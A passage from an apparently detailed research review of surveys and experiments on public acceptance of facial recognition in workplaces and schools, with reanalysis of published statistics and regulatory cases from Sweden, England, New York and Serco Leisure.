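Kugler tested the effect of accuracy information with random assignment. In January 2023 the survey company CloudResearch recruited 608 American adults, matched to the census on age and sex. Each read one of three short descriptions before rating five of the government uses from the October survey:

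- One description said that the software was highly accurate with good photographs, and that government tests had confirmed its improvement.
- Another described trouble with poor photographs, and with identifying women and ethnic minorities, and said that government tests still found false negatives, in which the software fails to recognise someone it should.
- The remaining description had the same warnings but mentioned false positives, in which the software matches someone to the wrong person.

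All the statements were true, and Kugler varied the descriptions by leaving out any facts that pointed the other way. Respondents had to spend at least 20 seconds on the page and then answered two questions that checked what they had taken from it.

The descriptions clearly changed beliefs about the software. Only 3% of people who read the favourable description thought facial recognition was "not very effective", compared with 24% and 26% of those who read the two unfavourable ones. When asked which finding they had read about, more than 70% of each unfavourable group chose one of the two answers about errors, but many did not remember which type of error it was. Only 39.1% of the false-negative group chose the correct answer. The results barely changed when Kugler left out everyone who had answered this question wrongly.

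The assigned description affected comfort much less than it affected beliefs about effectiveness. Kugler reports the effects as eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that the description accounts for. It was 11.4% for beliefs about effectiveness and 1.7% to 3.4% for comfort with the five uses. The effect on comfort was smallest for cameras at a high school entrance and largest for searching a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants.

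These shares are easier to understand as percentage points. If the two unfavourable descriptions had about the same effect, a share of 1.7% corresponds to a gap of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation between the favourable description and the unfavourable ones. For a use that about 70% of people accept, that is roughly nine points. The same rough conversion gives a gap of about 16 points for the marathon search. Each gap includes any gain from the favourable description as well as any loss from the unfavourable ones. In the October survey, where nobody read about accuracy, comfort was mostly between the levels for the favourable and unfavourable descriptions, so the unfavourable descriptions alone probably lowered comfort with the school cameras by less than nine points. The exact split is uncertain because that survey used a different sample.

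Kugler's footnote gives a p-value below 0.001 for the school result and 0.005 for a result about a car thief. Judging by the other figures printed beside them, the two values were probably swapped. Either way, results this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Kugler concludes that belief in near-perfect accuracy is not the only reason people accept facial recognition, since most were comfortable with most of the uses even after reading about errors. Comfort may also have held up because about three-quarters of those who read about errors still thought the software was at least somewhat effective. Accuracy mattered least at the school entrance, perhaps because the guard there could correct a mistake on the spot, whereas a spectator wrongly matched to a warrant at a marathon might be arrested. Kugler did not test this explanation.

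In two of the five uses, respondents were slightly more uncomfortable with false positives than with false negatives. The consequences of each error depend on the use. A false positive at the school entrance lets a stranger in, whereas one in a search for wanted people stops someone innocent. Respondents would have had to work this out, and few probably did, since many confused the two types of error.

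This is the only randomised test of accuracy information in this report that covers a school, and it covers only the entrance. The report has no comparable tests for time clocks, classroom registers or factory-floor cameras. Negative information about accuracy could matter more for those uses, because a wrong match at a time clock might cost a worker an hour's pay.

### Questions sent to people in the places they visited

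*Understanding People's Privacy Attitudes Towards Video Analytics Technologies*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, asked people about the places they were in at the time, whereas most surveys ask people to imagine a place. The researchers recruited 123 adults with Android phones in the Pittsburgh area between May and November 2019. An app tracked each participant's location for ten days. When participants reached a shop, workplace, library or similar venue, the app sent them a short scenario in which that venue used cameras in a particular way.

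The scenarios varied the purpose, the place and whether the software identified individuals. They also varied how long the operator kept the footage and the analysis, whether it shared the data, and whether it recorded who people were with. The 16 purposes included ordinary surveillance without face matching, and the researchers used 102 of the possible combinations. Participants had to answer two questions about the details correctly before giving their views. They responded to 2,328 scenarios, about 19 each, and 68% of the answers came within 15 minutes.

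The researchers varied the details at random, but only among scenarios plausible for the place, and participants decided where to go. No participant in a park was asked about employee attendance, for example, so an apparent effect of purpose can be partly an effect of place.

The results for work were among the most negative in the study:

| Scenario | Would allow | Would deny |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surveillance cameras, no face matching | 67% | 33% |
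| Identifying known shoplifters and criminals | 52% | 48% |
| Using faces in place of identity cards | 40% | 60% |
| Tracking attendance | 28% | 72% |
| Detecting employees' mood and predicting productivity | 22% | 78% |

Attendance tracking and the search for known criminals both rely on matching faces to a list, yet the shares willing to allow them differed by 24 points. The productivity scenario included software that read employees' moods, so its 22% does not measure views on tracking output alone. The attendance scenario also went further than Pew's short phrase. The final paper, *Understanding Privacy Expectations and Preferences in the Age of Video Analytics* (2021), shows that some versions had the software record who the employee was with. That may be why the 28% is lower than the 43% of Americans with a view who accepted attendance tracking in Pew's June 2019 survey. The 123 participants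 were also unusual in that 72% had a degree and more than half were aged 25 to 34.

The paper also estimates each feature's effect with the others held constant, and purpose had the strongest effect. It reports that participants were 23.5 times "more likely" to deny the productivity scenario than ordinary surveillance. That figure is a ratio of odds, which readers can easily mistake for a ratio of probabilities. Denials rose from 33% for ordinary surveillance to 78% for productivity, a little more than double. The corresponding odds ratios were about 13 for attendance and 5.5 for using faces as identity cards. These ratios are so large partly because the model compares answers within one person, and people differed widely in how readily they denied anything.

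The type of place had less effect than the purpose. Participants denied more scenarios in libraries, restaurants and petrol stations than in large public places, and fewer in stations and at bus stops. Workplaces and educational venues did not differ significantly from large public places, but this is weak evidence that the setting makes no difference, because the estimates are imprecise. Compared with large public places, the odds of a denial could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.6 to more than 4 times as high in workplaces, and from about 0.25 to 1.6 times as high in educational venues. There is no separate result for any one use in schools.

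How long the operator kept the footage made no significant difference to whether people would allow it. Similarly, in another of Kugler's experiments, with 642 adults in August 2023, respondents were no less comfortable with police tracing a suspect's movements over the past week than with police finding where the suspect was at that moment. In the Canadian theft survey, only 13 of the undecided people mentioned the use or storage of data. People may find time limits hard to judge, and none of these experiments compared a month of storage with the unlimited storage in the theft scenario.

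Participants became more likely to deny scenarios over the ten days of questions, and by the end 61% said they were more concerned than before. Most of those attributed the change to what they had learned from taking part. One participant wrote that some uses they had never considered "freaked me out". A long list of surveillance questions can therefore lower acceptance by itself, at least when people answer them over several days, which is another reason to vary their order.

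### Separating the purpose from the data

A survey question that mentions a purpose usually also implies a type of data. A question about productivity suggests constant observation, while one about attendance suggests a single record in the morning. To measure the effects of purpose and data type separately, researchers have to combine them at random, and the studies that come closest have not done so for facial recognition at work.

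Seng and colleagues tested whether stating the purpose of facial recognition changes people's answers. In June and July 2019 they surveyed 314 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw 14 scenarios in random order, drawn at random from a set of 35, with no two from the same setting. In some settings, one version gave the reason for using facial recognition and another did not.

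Respondents were more comfortable with tracking people at a public event when told it was for safety and law enforcement. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the effect of giving accuracy information in the school entrance scenario. In shops, promising customers information about deals made no detectable difference. Giving the purpose as preventing shoplifting and violence may have increased comfort, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

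The positive result is weak. A difference that large had a 0.049 probability of arising by chance, barely below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the researchers ran about 15 such tests on comfort, so one false positive would be unsurprising. The only school scenario, taking attendance automatically in class, had a single version, so it could not be used to test wording. None of the scenarios involved employers monitoring staff.

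Vitak and Zimmer's *Surveillance and the future of work* (2023) is the best randomised study of monitoring at work, but it did not ask about facial recognition. It surveyed the 645 home workers mentioned earlier. Each vignette described new company software and combined one of 14 types of data with one of 13 purposes, one of six recipients and one of four conditions on when the monitoring would happen, giving 4,368 possible vignettes. Each respondent rated 35 of them, drawn at random, for how appropriate and how concerning they were.

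The type of data, the purpose, who receives the data and the conditions all had significant effects on how appropriate workers found the collection. Judging by the test statistics, the type of data accounts for more than 90% of the variation in appropriateness that the four features explain. Purpose and recipient account for about 4% each, and the conditions for less than 1%. Workers rated most types of data that were personal or unrelated to work, including video or images of their home workspace, as less appropriate to collect than the content of work emails. They rated only time spent working as more appropriate.

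This seems to contradict the Pittsburgh study, where purpose mattered most. The results probably differ because the studies counted different things as purposes. The Pittsburgh study treated "tracking attendance" and "detecting mood" as purposes, although they also involve different data. Pew's three uses of facial recognition at work also varied both the purpose and the data. When the wording separates the two, the reason for monitoring affects answers less than the information the employer collects.

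That conclusion has limits, because most of the 13 purposes were ordinary management aims, such as improving productivity or making sure staff followed the rules. None would protect employees as directly as catching someone who was stealing from their colleagues, and a purpose like that might have mattered more. The home setting may also have strengthened the effect of data type, since some of the data came from private rooms.

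The study also shows that answers depend on whether a question asks about appropriateness or concern. The same people rated the same vignettes on two seven-point scales, and on average they leaned towards agreeing both that the monitoring was appropriate (4.17) and that it would concern them (4.87). The two ratings were only moderately correlated (−0.38). Asking only one of the questions would have missed either the acceptance or the concern.

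No factorial experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have covered facial recognition of employees or pupils. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments, with more than 2,000 respondents, on how awareness of the state's intentions affects people's reactions to digital surveillance in China, including public cameras and smartphone tracking. This is close to the question of an employer's hidden motives, but a worker's relationship with an employer is different from a citizen's with an authoritarian government.

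### Hiding individual answers

The studies described so far all rely on people saying what they think. Employees may not be candid in a survey from their employer, and pupils may not be when answering in front of a teacher. A list experiment protects them because researchers cannot tell from the answers what any one person thinks. It is unrelated to the list questions that Pew uses.

Researchers divide the sample at random. People in one group see, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the other group see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would accept facial recognition cameras at my workplace". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% of people accept the cameras. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person in the second group accepts them, unless that person agrees with all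 five statements or none.

The method can produce very different results from direct questions. The University of Southern California's Dornsife College describes a study in which direct surveys overstated Chinese citizens' support for the Communist Party by up to 28.5 percentage points. That is an extreme case, since people there may fear the government. The gap would probably be much smaller for American or British workers, who face little pressure in an online survey by an outside pollster.

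No list experiment on facial recognition in workplaces or schools appears to exist, possibly in part because the method needs very large samples. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be almost nine points, compared with about two if all 2,000 were asked directly. The method would be most useful inside a company, where staff have reason to overstate their acceptance, but few companies are large enough.

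### Ranking the effects

The table ranks five features of a question by the largest clear difference the evidence supports. The sizes come from different surveys and scales, so gaps of a few points between rows mean little.

| Feature | Size | Comparison | Is the size causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, with the data it involves | 36 points | Attendance against facial expressions, Pew, 2022 | Yes for the whole phrase, since the same people judged both in shuffled order. The share due to purpose alone is unknown |
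| Named cost | About 24 points | A 25-minute queue against none at an airport, Kugler | Yes, through random assignment |
| Operator | 20 points | Pausing sales to schools against sales to police, Ada Lovelace Institute | No. Other questions had described different uses for each |
| Answer options | 16 points | Leaving out neutral answers on police software that is 80% accurate, Castro | No. This is a recalculation |
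| Accuracy information | About 9 points | Favourable against unfavourable facts, school entrance, Kugler | Yes, through random assignment. The conversion to points is approximate |

The evidence is strongest for ranking purpose first, because several studies with different samples found gaps of 24 points or more between purposes. Whether mentioning a loss ranks second depends on how the question describes that loss. A specific loss to the respondent had a large effect, while the vaguer losses in the Center for Data Innovation poll lowered support for limits on facial recognition by eight points at most.

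The order of the other three factors (operator, answer options and accuracy) could easily change. The operator's effect is hard to separate from the purpose's, because police and schools use the technology for different things and nobody has randomly varied the operator while keeping the use the same. The figure for answer options comes from leaving out neutral answers, which raises agreement with police use at 80% accuracy from 39% to 55%. Accuracy would tie with the operator for third place if it caused the 20-point rise in the police questions.

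Of the three causal effect estimates, only the one for accuracy comes from random assignment in a school scenario. The workplace figure comes from a list of items that all respondents answered, and no experiment has yet randomly assigned employees to different descriptions of the same facial recognition camera.

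## Differences by sector, age, trust and country

People give different answers to the same question, and surveys often break those answers down by sector. "Public or private" can describe the person on camera, such as a tax officer or a shop assistant, or the organisation that runs the camera, such as a police force or a supermarket. The two meanings overlap in workplaces, because a public servant's employer is a public body.

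### Public servants and the theft scenario

Doberstein and colleagues used a regression on the 3,355 Canadian answers to the theft scenario to estimate the effect of each of four characteristics while holding the other three constant. Public servants, people over 30 and people who trusted others in general were less likely to accept the cameras. The fourth characteristic, trust in colleagues, had no statistically significant effect.

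The researchers had predicted all three results. They reasoned that people who distrust others would welcome a system that makes trust less necessary, and that public servants expect more privacy because strong unions help to set their working conditions. The wording may also have affected public servants' answers. In the scenario, "the company" is planning the cameras, so they had to imagine either their own department or a private firm.

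The sizes of these effects are harder to interpret than their direction because the regression uses odds, which here means the number of people who accept the cameras for each person who rejects them. With 41% on each side, the odds for the whole sample are 1. If the odds fall by 20%, to 0.8, acceptance among people who chose a side drops from 50% to 44%, so the chance of accepting falls by less than 20%.

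The article's table is also easy to misread because it gives the change in odds for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a characteristic varies across the sample. That suits a scale such as trust in others, which runs from 0 to 10. But being a public servant is a yes-or-no characteristic, and the difference between no and yes is more than two standard deviations. The article's description of public servants as 20% less likely than private sector employees to accept the cameras doesn't account for this.

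The article does not give the difference in odds between public servants and other respondents, but it can be calculated from the published figures. Public servants make up 967 of the 3,355 respondents (28.8%), so the standard deviation is √(0.288 × 0.712) = 0.453. If the odds of accepting are multiplied by 0.8 for each standard deviation, the difference between the two groups is a factor of 0.8^(1/0.453) = 0.61. Public servants' odds of accepting are therefore about 39% lower. The same calculation for age gives 47%, compared with 26% in the text.

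| | Public servants against everyone else | Over 30 against 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample in the first group | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| Standard deviation | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Published fall in odds per standard deviation | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| Implied fall in odds between the groups | 39% | 47% |
| Rough acceptance in each group | 34% against 44% | 36% against 49% |

The last row is based on the assumption that 18% of each group answered "it depends". The age calculation uses 2,127 people over 30, the total from the article's age table, because the article's count of 2,217 is a mistake.

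A chi-squared test in the article also supports the larger figures. It compared the answers of younger and older private sector respondents and gave a value of 47.2. In a sample of that size, a 13-point gap in acceptance would produce a value of about 40, while the six-point gap implied by the text would produce about 10. The larger gaps barely change the earlier estimate of overall Canadian acceptance, about 39%.

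In the published estimate, each standard deviation of extra trust in others lowers the odds of acceptance by 12%, so someone two standard deviations more trusting than another person has about 23% lower odds. The survey did not measure trust in the employer, which is probably the kind of trust that matters most when the employer controls the footage.

Public servants wrote most of the comments about performance appraisal, about 21 of 26, or 89% after weighting the two sectors to equal size. Their work may be harder to judge from a recording. One public servant commented that creativity cannot be measured or scripted.

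### Ratings of devices that monitor public servants

The same Canadians also all rated twelve devices for monitoring public servants, scoring each from 0 to 100 for intrusiveness and from 0 to 6 for reasonableness. *An Empirical Assessment of the Intrusiveness and Reasonableness of Emerging Work Surveillance* (Charbonneau and Doberstein, 2020) reports the results. Participants had either a social worker or a tax collector in mind, and which one they considered made no significant difference, according to REMI Network's *Canadians oppose emerging surveillance technologies* (2020).

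Respondents gave the worst ratings to hidden cameras that track movement around the office and time employees' breaks, badges that analyse the wearer's voice and location, and software that takes random photographs through the computer's camera. They rated reports on internet use more favourably. Charbonneau and Doberstein wrote in the magazine Policy Options that respondents considered only the mildest technologies, such as a voluntary wellness app, reasonable. None of the published summaries gives a separate score for facial recognition, so the hidden cameras are the closest comparison.

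Public servants were more concerned about intrusiveness than other citizens, by 10% to 17% according to a Université Laval summary. The summary does not explain whether these figures are points on the scale or relative differences. It attributes the gap to public servants imagining themselves under surveillance, while other citizens judged the surveillance of somebody else. This is plausible and matches Pew's finding that Americans in paid work oppose employers' use of facial recognition more than other adults do. If it is right, surveys of the general public understate the objections of the people on camera.

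The Laval summary's advice to managers states that Canadians tolerate physical monitoring better than digital monitoring, but its results section reports the opposite, as do Charbonneau and Doberstein.

The two researchers explain the preference for digital monitoring by its clearer link to performance. This seems to conflict with the theft scenario, where many undecided people accepted cameras for security but not for judging performance. The answers may differ because people rated the devices without being told of any thefts. In that case, the most obvious legitimate reason to monitor people is to check that they are working, and cameras do that badly.

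### Trust in whoever runs the camera

Most research comparing public and private use asks which organisations people trust with facial recognition. Nicholas Dynon, a doctoral candidate at Massey University in New Zealand, reviewed 15 American, British and Australian studies in *In your face* (Breaking Views, 2024) and found that people generally accepted government use more than private use. In workplaces, people gave limited support to security uses and even less to tracking employees' location or behaviour.

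Three surveys asked directly about trust. In June 2019, Pew found that 56% of American adults trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers, according to VentureBeat. Like the 2019 attendance figure, these percentages are based on all respondents, including those who skipped the questions. Without those people, they would be about 64%, 41% and 21%.

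Katsanis and colleagues asked 4,048 Americans in late 2020 about a longer list of organisations, including employers and schools. Majorities trusted both with facial images, but not with DNA. The article gives no exact percentages for either, but the highest scores were 68.1% for healthcare providers and 66.4% for health researchers, so the figures for employers and schools must be between 50% and 66%.

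Australian researchers asked a similar question in April and May 2024. According to FindBiometrics, 60% of respondents trusted the police, 57% healthcare organisations, 19% shops and 17% technology companies. Government News' *Most support government use of facial recognition* reports that 42% trusted government departments and that schools and workplaces ranked lower.

| Operator | United States, June 2019 | United States, late 2020 | Australia, 2024 |
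|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 56% | Majority trust | 60% |
| Healthcare providers | Not asked | 68% | 57% |
| Government | Not asked | Majority distrust (state and federal) | 42% |
| Employers | Not asked | 50% to 66% | 19% to 42% |
| Schools | Not asked | 50% to 66% | 19% to 42% |
| Shops | Not asked | Majority distrust | 19% |
| Technology companies | 36% | Majority distrust | 17% |
| Advertisers | 18% | Majority distrust | No figure |

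The police and healthcare providers rank near the top in every survey that includes them, and technology companies rank near the bottom. Employers and schools rank less consistently, above the government in the American survey but below it in the Australian one.

The question wording probably explains part of the difference. Katsanis and colleagues asked about "facial images and facial imaging data", which could suggest the photograph on a staff pass, while the Australian survey asked about facial recognition. The American respondents were also volunteers from an opt-in panel. National differences could contribute too, but the two surveys cannot isolate them.

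The American answers also show that "government" is too broad a category. Most respondents trusted the police and intelligence agencies but distrusted the state and federal governments. Katsanis and colleagues suspect that people fear secondary uses of their data. The police have an obvious reason to identify faces, while "the federal government" could use them for anything. People might likewise trust "the security team at your workplace" more than "your employer", although nobody seems to have tested this.

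Trust in an operator is a weak guide to whether people accept what it does. In Australia, 57% supported facial recognition for access to government services, but only 42% trusted government departments to use it. By contrast, most of the people Katsanis and colleagues surveyed in the United States trusted employers with facial images, but fewer than half of those asked about attendance tracking called it acceptable. A person may trust an employer to store the data carefully and still not want to be tracked.

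### Why the age results conflict

Canadians aged 18 to 30 accepted the theft cameras more often than older Canadians did. They also seem to want more transparency, since Doberstein and colleagues report that younger people made 62% of the comments expressing a high concern for transparency and 61% of those suspecting surveillance for its own sake.

The 62% is a weighted share that treats the two age groups as equal in size. Judging by the weights, people under 31 wrote only about 40% of the 171 transparency comments, or roughly 68. The article describes the weights as shares of the total sample, but they put under-31s at 29%, when they are 37% of all respondents. The 29% is close to their expected share of undecided respondents. If the weights are based on that group, about half of the undecided under-31s raised transparency, compared with fewer than a third of the undecided over-30s.

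Only the undecided 18% could comment, so the two findings concern different people. Doberstein and colleagues still conclude from these comments that younger employees do not accept cameras "unquestioningly".

The conflict is sharper in the device ratings, because they came from the same respondents. In those ratings, people aged 18 to 30 were less accepting than older people. Policy Options reports that younger people found random photographs and internet monitoring, for example, more intrusive and less reasonable. American results also vary. Rainie and Duggan found no significant age difference on the theft scenario in 2015. In December 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, younger adults were more opposed than older ones to using facial recognition to track attendance and breaks. Men under 50 stood out most, with 64% opposed to tracking breaks,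 compared with about half or fewer of older men and of women in either age group.

Pew's 2015 American survey may have been too small to detect an age difference like the 13-point one in Canada. If about 80 of its 461 respondents were under 31, acceptance in the two age groups would have had to differ by around 15 points before Pew could rule out chance. The 2022 survey had 11,004 respondents, so sample size cannot explain its result.

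The purpose of the monitoring explains more. In the theft scenario the cameras protect employees' belongings, while tracking breaks and logging internet use serve only the employer. Young people could be more willing than older people to accept cameras in general and still object more strongly when the cameras measure their time. Pew's results for three uses support the idea that age effects depend on purpose, because roughly seven in ten adults of every age opposed analysing facial expressions.

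Employment status probably affects views in the United States, where many people over 50 are retired and will not have their breaks timed. It cannot be the whole explanation, because many women under 50 also work, and women under 50 were less opposed than men of the same age. The Canadian data cannot be used to check the effect of employment status, because the researchers counted everyone outside the public sector as a private sector worker.

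The age bands could also hide a pattern common to both countries. People aged 31 to 49 are grouped with older adults in the Canadian analysis and with younger adults in Pew's. If they object most, the youngest adults would look more accepting than the rest in Canada, and the under-50s would look more opposed than the rest in the United States. Doberstein and colleagues cite an American study of police practices in which middle-aged people had greater privacy concerns than both younger and older people. The age groups in both surveys' published results are too broad to settle this for workplace cameras, but the original data could settle it.

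Whether older or younger people are more accepting of facial recognition also depends on who operates it. In Pew's 2019 survey, 67% of Americans over 65 trusted the police with facial recognition, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 29. Katsanis and colleagues found that older respondents were less trusting of advertisers. In Australia, the OAIC reported in 2026 that older people were especially favourable towards uses for public safety.

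### Gender, race, education and familiarity

Gender has no consistent effect either. In December 2022 American men were more opposed than women to all three of Pew's workplace uses, but only among the under-50s. Stark, Stanhaus and Anthony found the reverse in Pew's 2015 data, where employed women were much less likely than employed men to accept the theft cameras. Neither survey asked men and women to explain the difference, so any explanation is a guess. In the 2015 scenario the company could keep the footage indefinitely, and women may have had more reason to worry about who would look at it. A system that logs breaks raises that worry less directly.

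Racial differences in views on police use of facial recognition can be a poor guide to views on employers' use. About 60% of white Americans trusted the police with facial recognition in 2019, compared with 43% of Black Americans. But the Pew Research Center found that white adults were more opposed than Black or Hispanic adults to employers using it for attendance tracking and expression analysis. Asian adults were more opposed than Black or Hispanic adults to all three workplace uses in the survey.

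Black Americans were less opposed even though a quarter of them said that employers' systems would definitely recognise some skin tones better than others, compared with 23% of Asian adults and 16% each of white and Hispanic adults. Expecting bias evidently does not necessarily lead to opposition, and experience of policing may explain why the patterns differ between the two operators. The published comparisons by race do not adjust for education or employment, so differences in those could explain some of the gaps.

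Education had the clearest relationship with opposition in Pew's survey. Using facial recognition to track breaks was opposed by 63% of people with at least a bachelor's degree, 54% of those with some college but no bachelor's degree, and 40% of those with a high school education or less. People with less education were also more likely to be unsure. Excluding unsure answers, opposition was 75%, 68% and 56%, so uncertainty explains only a small part of the gap.

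In Pew's results, people who had heard of facial recognition at work were more likely both to favour and to oppose it than people who had heard nothing. Awareness seems to make people more likely to have an opinion, without pushing them in one direction. It was also higher among men, Asian adults and college graduates, groups that tended to be more opposed, so its separate effect is hard to measure. For government uses, Dynon's review suggests that familiarity does bring acceptance.

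Katsanis and colleagues found much less variation. Demographic characteristics had little or no effect on whether their respondents accepted the eight uses of facial recognition, including attendance tracking. The researchers had expected sharper divisions, particularly by race. People who volunteer for online surveys may have similar attitudes to data whatever their background, which would reduce the differences. Pew also had more than five times as many respondents, which makes small gaps easier to detect. Sample size cannot explain a 23-point gap in education, but Katsanis and colleagues did not ask about tracking breaks, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

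### China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States

The main international comparison covers facial recognition in general. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed 6,633 people in four countries online in August and September 2019. They recruited respondents through mobile apps and websites that offered small rewards, and set quotas to match each country's internet users. The results exclude people who had never heard of the technology, 8.1% of the total.

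| | Accept | Neither | Oppose | Accept use by central government | Accept use by private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 25% | 9% | 60% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 28% | 22% | 47% | 20% |
| United States | 48% | 28% | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Germany | 38% | 31% | 31% | 37% | 15% |

The first three columns come from a question about accepting or opposing facial recognition "in general", so respondents could answer with any use in mind, such as unlocking a phone. A high figure for China therefore gives no reason to expect Chinese workers to welcome cameras in a factory. A later question asked where facial recognition would be useful. Its options included schools or universities but no workplace, and the article does not give the share who chose schools.

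Kostka and colleagues also warn that some Chinese respondents may have hidden their opposition out of caution towards the state. Respondents elsewhere could be confused about the technology. A fifth of German respondents reported seeing it in streets and stations, although only one Berlin station had tried it by then.

The operator columns are more relevant to workplaces. Acceptance of use by private companies was low in every country, and the United States had the highest figure for companies and the lowest for central government. Ritchie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States when they compared it with Britain and Australia. A private employer might therefore meet less resistance in the United States than in Germany, though respondents may have been thinking of shops or technology firms rather than employers.

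The most popular operator was a partnership between government and business, which 48% of Americans and 58% of Germans accepted. Only 38% of Germans accepted facial recognition in general, so some must have been choosing the least bad operator or imagining a more acceptable use.

Within each country, beliefs about the technology predicted acceptance better than demographics did. People who thought it more reliable than other ways of checking identity had about twice the odds of accepting it in all four countries. Ethnic minority status had no significant effect in any of them. High earners were more accepting in China, Britain and the United States, but in Germany their odds of accepting it were 41% lower than those of low earners. In the article's regression, older people were slightly more accepting in Britain and the United States, and age had no significant effect in China or Germany,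 although the article's discussion describes acceptance as generally higher among younger people.

Later international evidence on workplaces and schools is thin. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to artificial intelligence and found that only about 26 (10.4%) compared several countries. Newer national surveys can't replace such comparisons because their questions differ. For example, the Home Office's January 2025 survey, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, was designed to compare social groups in England and Wales but covered only police use.

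For workplaces, the theft scenario used in the United States and Canada is the closest to the same question being asked in two countries. No published survey appears to have asked representative samples in several countries the same question about facial recognition in schools at the same time.

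## What happened where the cameras were installed

Most people who answer these surveys have to imagine the cameras. Some employers and schools have installed them, and papers from regulators and education authorities describe how the systems worked, whom the operators asked and what happened to people who objected.

Most of these cases fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, or the version the UK kept after leaving the EU. Both prohibit using face data to identify people unless a listed exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but only when people give it freely.

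### A classroom register in Sweden

Anderstorps gymnasium, an upper secondary school in the northern Swedish town of Skellefteå, tested facial recognition for taking attendance with 22 pupils for three weeks. None of the school surveys measured opinion of this use on its own. A camera filmed pupils as they entered the classroom, and software compared the images with stored photographs. The municipal school board estimated that a manual roll call took ten minutes a lesson and that the cameras would save the school 17,280 hours a year, equivalent to more than 100,000 roll calls.

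The board asked the pupils' guardians for explicit approval. On paper, refusing was easy, because pupils who preferred not to take part could answer an ordinary roll call. Those who joined could withdraw at any time. But Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the Swedish data protection authority's decision, does not give the number of guardians who refused, so the 22 acceptances are out of an unknown total.

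The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection fined the board 200,000 kronor (about 20,000 euros) and warned that the board's plans for further use would probably break the law too. This was the authority's first fine, according to its English summary, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The authority held that the consent was invalid because pupils depend on the school for grades and student finance, and so for later study and work. A government inquiry had thought consent could work for school photographs, but the authority considered attendance different because the school has a legal duty to check it and the result matters to the pupil. A Stockholm appeal court upheld the fine in June 2021 and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

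The ruling is about the relationship between a school and its pupils. The authority cites no family that felt pressured, and some guardians may have been happy with the trial.

### A canteen in England

Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, began letting them pay for lunch by fingerprint in 2016 and switched to facial recognition in March 2023. According to ITV News' *Chelmer Valley High School used facial recognition tech on pupils illegally* (2024), the school sent parents a letter with a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, and counted every family that did not return it as having agreed.

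The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that consent requires an affirmative act, so silence does not count. The ICO's *Reprimand* (2024) adds that most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves, and that the parents' slip took that decision away from them. The school consulted neither parents nor pupils before it started. The ICO reprimanded the school for failing to assess the risks in advance. The school kept the system after asking pupils to opt in.

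The school treated families that did not return the slip as consenting, as if a survey had counted every skipped question as a yes. Some of those families may have approved, and others may never have opened the letter. About half of the American parents CDT polled said they would opt out of biometric identity checks, but ticking a box in a survey takes less effort than finding and returning a form.

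The pupils and the canteen stayed the same when the default switched from opting out to opting in, so comparing participation before and after could have shown how much the effort of returning a slip matters. The ICO does not say how many slips were returned or how many pupils later opted in.

### New York's ban and the study behind it

TIME reports that the Lockport school district in western New York switched on a $1.4 million security system in January 2020, on condition that it put no students in the database of potential threats. The system scanned faces through 300 cameras (Foss, 2023, *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*). Parents challenged the system in court, and the state legislature suspended the use of biometric technology in schools while officials studied it. Lockport stopped using the system later that year.

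The law required the state's technology office to seek feedback from parents, teachers, administrators and outside experts, including at public hearings (FindLaw, *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*). According to the trade magazine American School & University, the office sent a survey to every school administrator in the state and to interested parties such as vendors and civil rights groups, and anyone else could also answer it.

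Biometric Update reports that most respondents to the public survey thought the risks of biometrics in schools outweighed the benefits, and that a majority named no use of the technology that schools should be allowed. StateScoop's *NY school personnel 'overwhelmingly against' biometric tech* lists privacy, data breaches, discrimination and wasted money among their concerns.

These answers are very different from those in Kugler's survey, where most people were comfortable with the cameras at the school entrance. The New York respondents chose to take part, which people with a grievance are more likely to do. They were also judging fingerprinting, DNA sequencing and gait analysis as well as facial recognition, while Kugler's scenario described a single use. The New York survey is therefore useful for identifying objections, but not for estimating how many parents held them.

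On 27 September 2023 the state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned facial recognition in public, private and charter schools. She let schools decide whether to use other biometrics, provided they considered various factors first, according to *Update on the Commissioner of Education's Determination* (2023), a summary by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King. The order was milder than what most respondents wanted. It was closer to the study's own assessment that fingerprint scanning carried fewer risks than collecting face templates.

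### Time clocks and doors at work

Serco Leisure runs leisure centres for British local authorities and community trusts. At 38 of them, employees clocked in and out by facing a scanner, which compared each new image with the templates stored on the device. This was one-to-many identification, although ITIF describes time clocks as one-to-one matching. The regulator's *Enforcement Notice* (ICO, 2024) records that the technology covered 2,283 people by November 2022, and that they had made about 7 million scans by the end of 2023. Serco and the ICO had each received one complaint about it.

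A company could present those figures as near-total acceptance. Serco said it had engaged with staff beforehand and that the system had been "well-received", according to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*.

According to the notice, Serco warned in its written procedures that refusing to enrol could lead to an investigation and then disciplinary action. When one employee complained, Serco offered a meeting with the software supplier to discuss privacy, and said the employee would have to use the system on returning to work. Serco had provided an alternative only once, for someone the scanner could not recognise.

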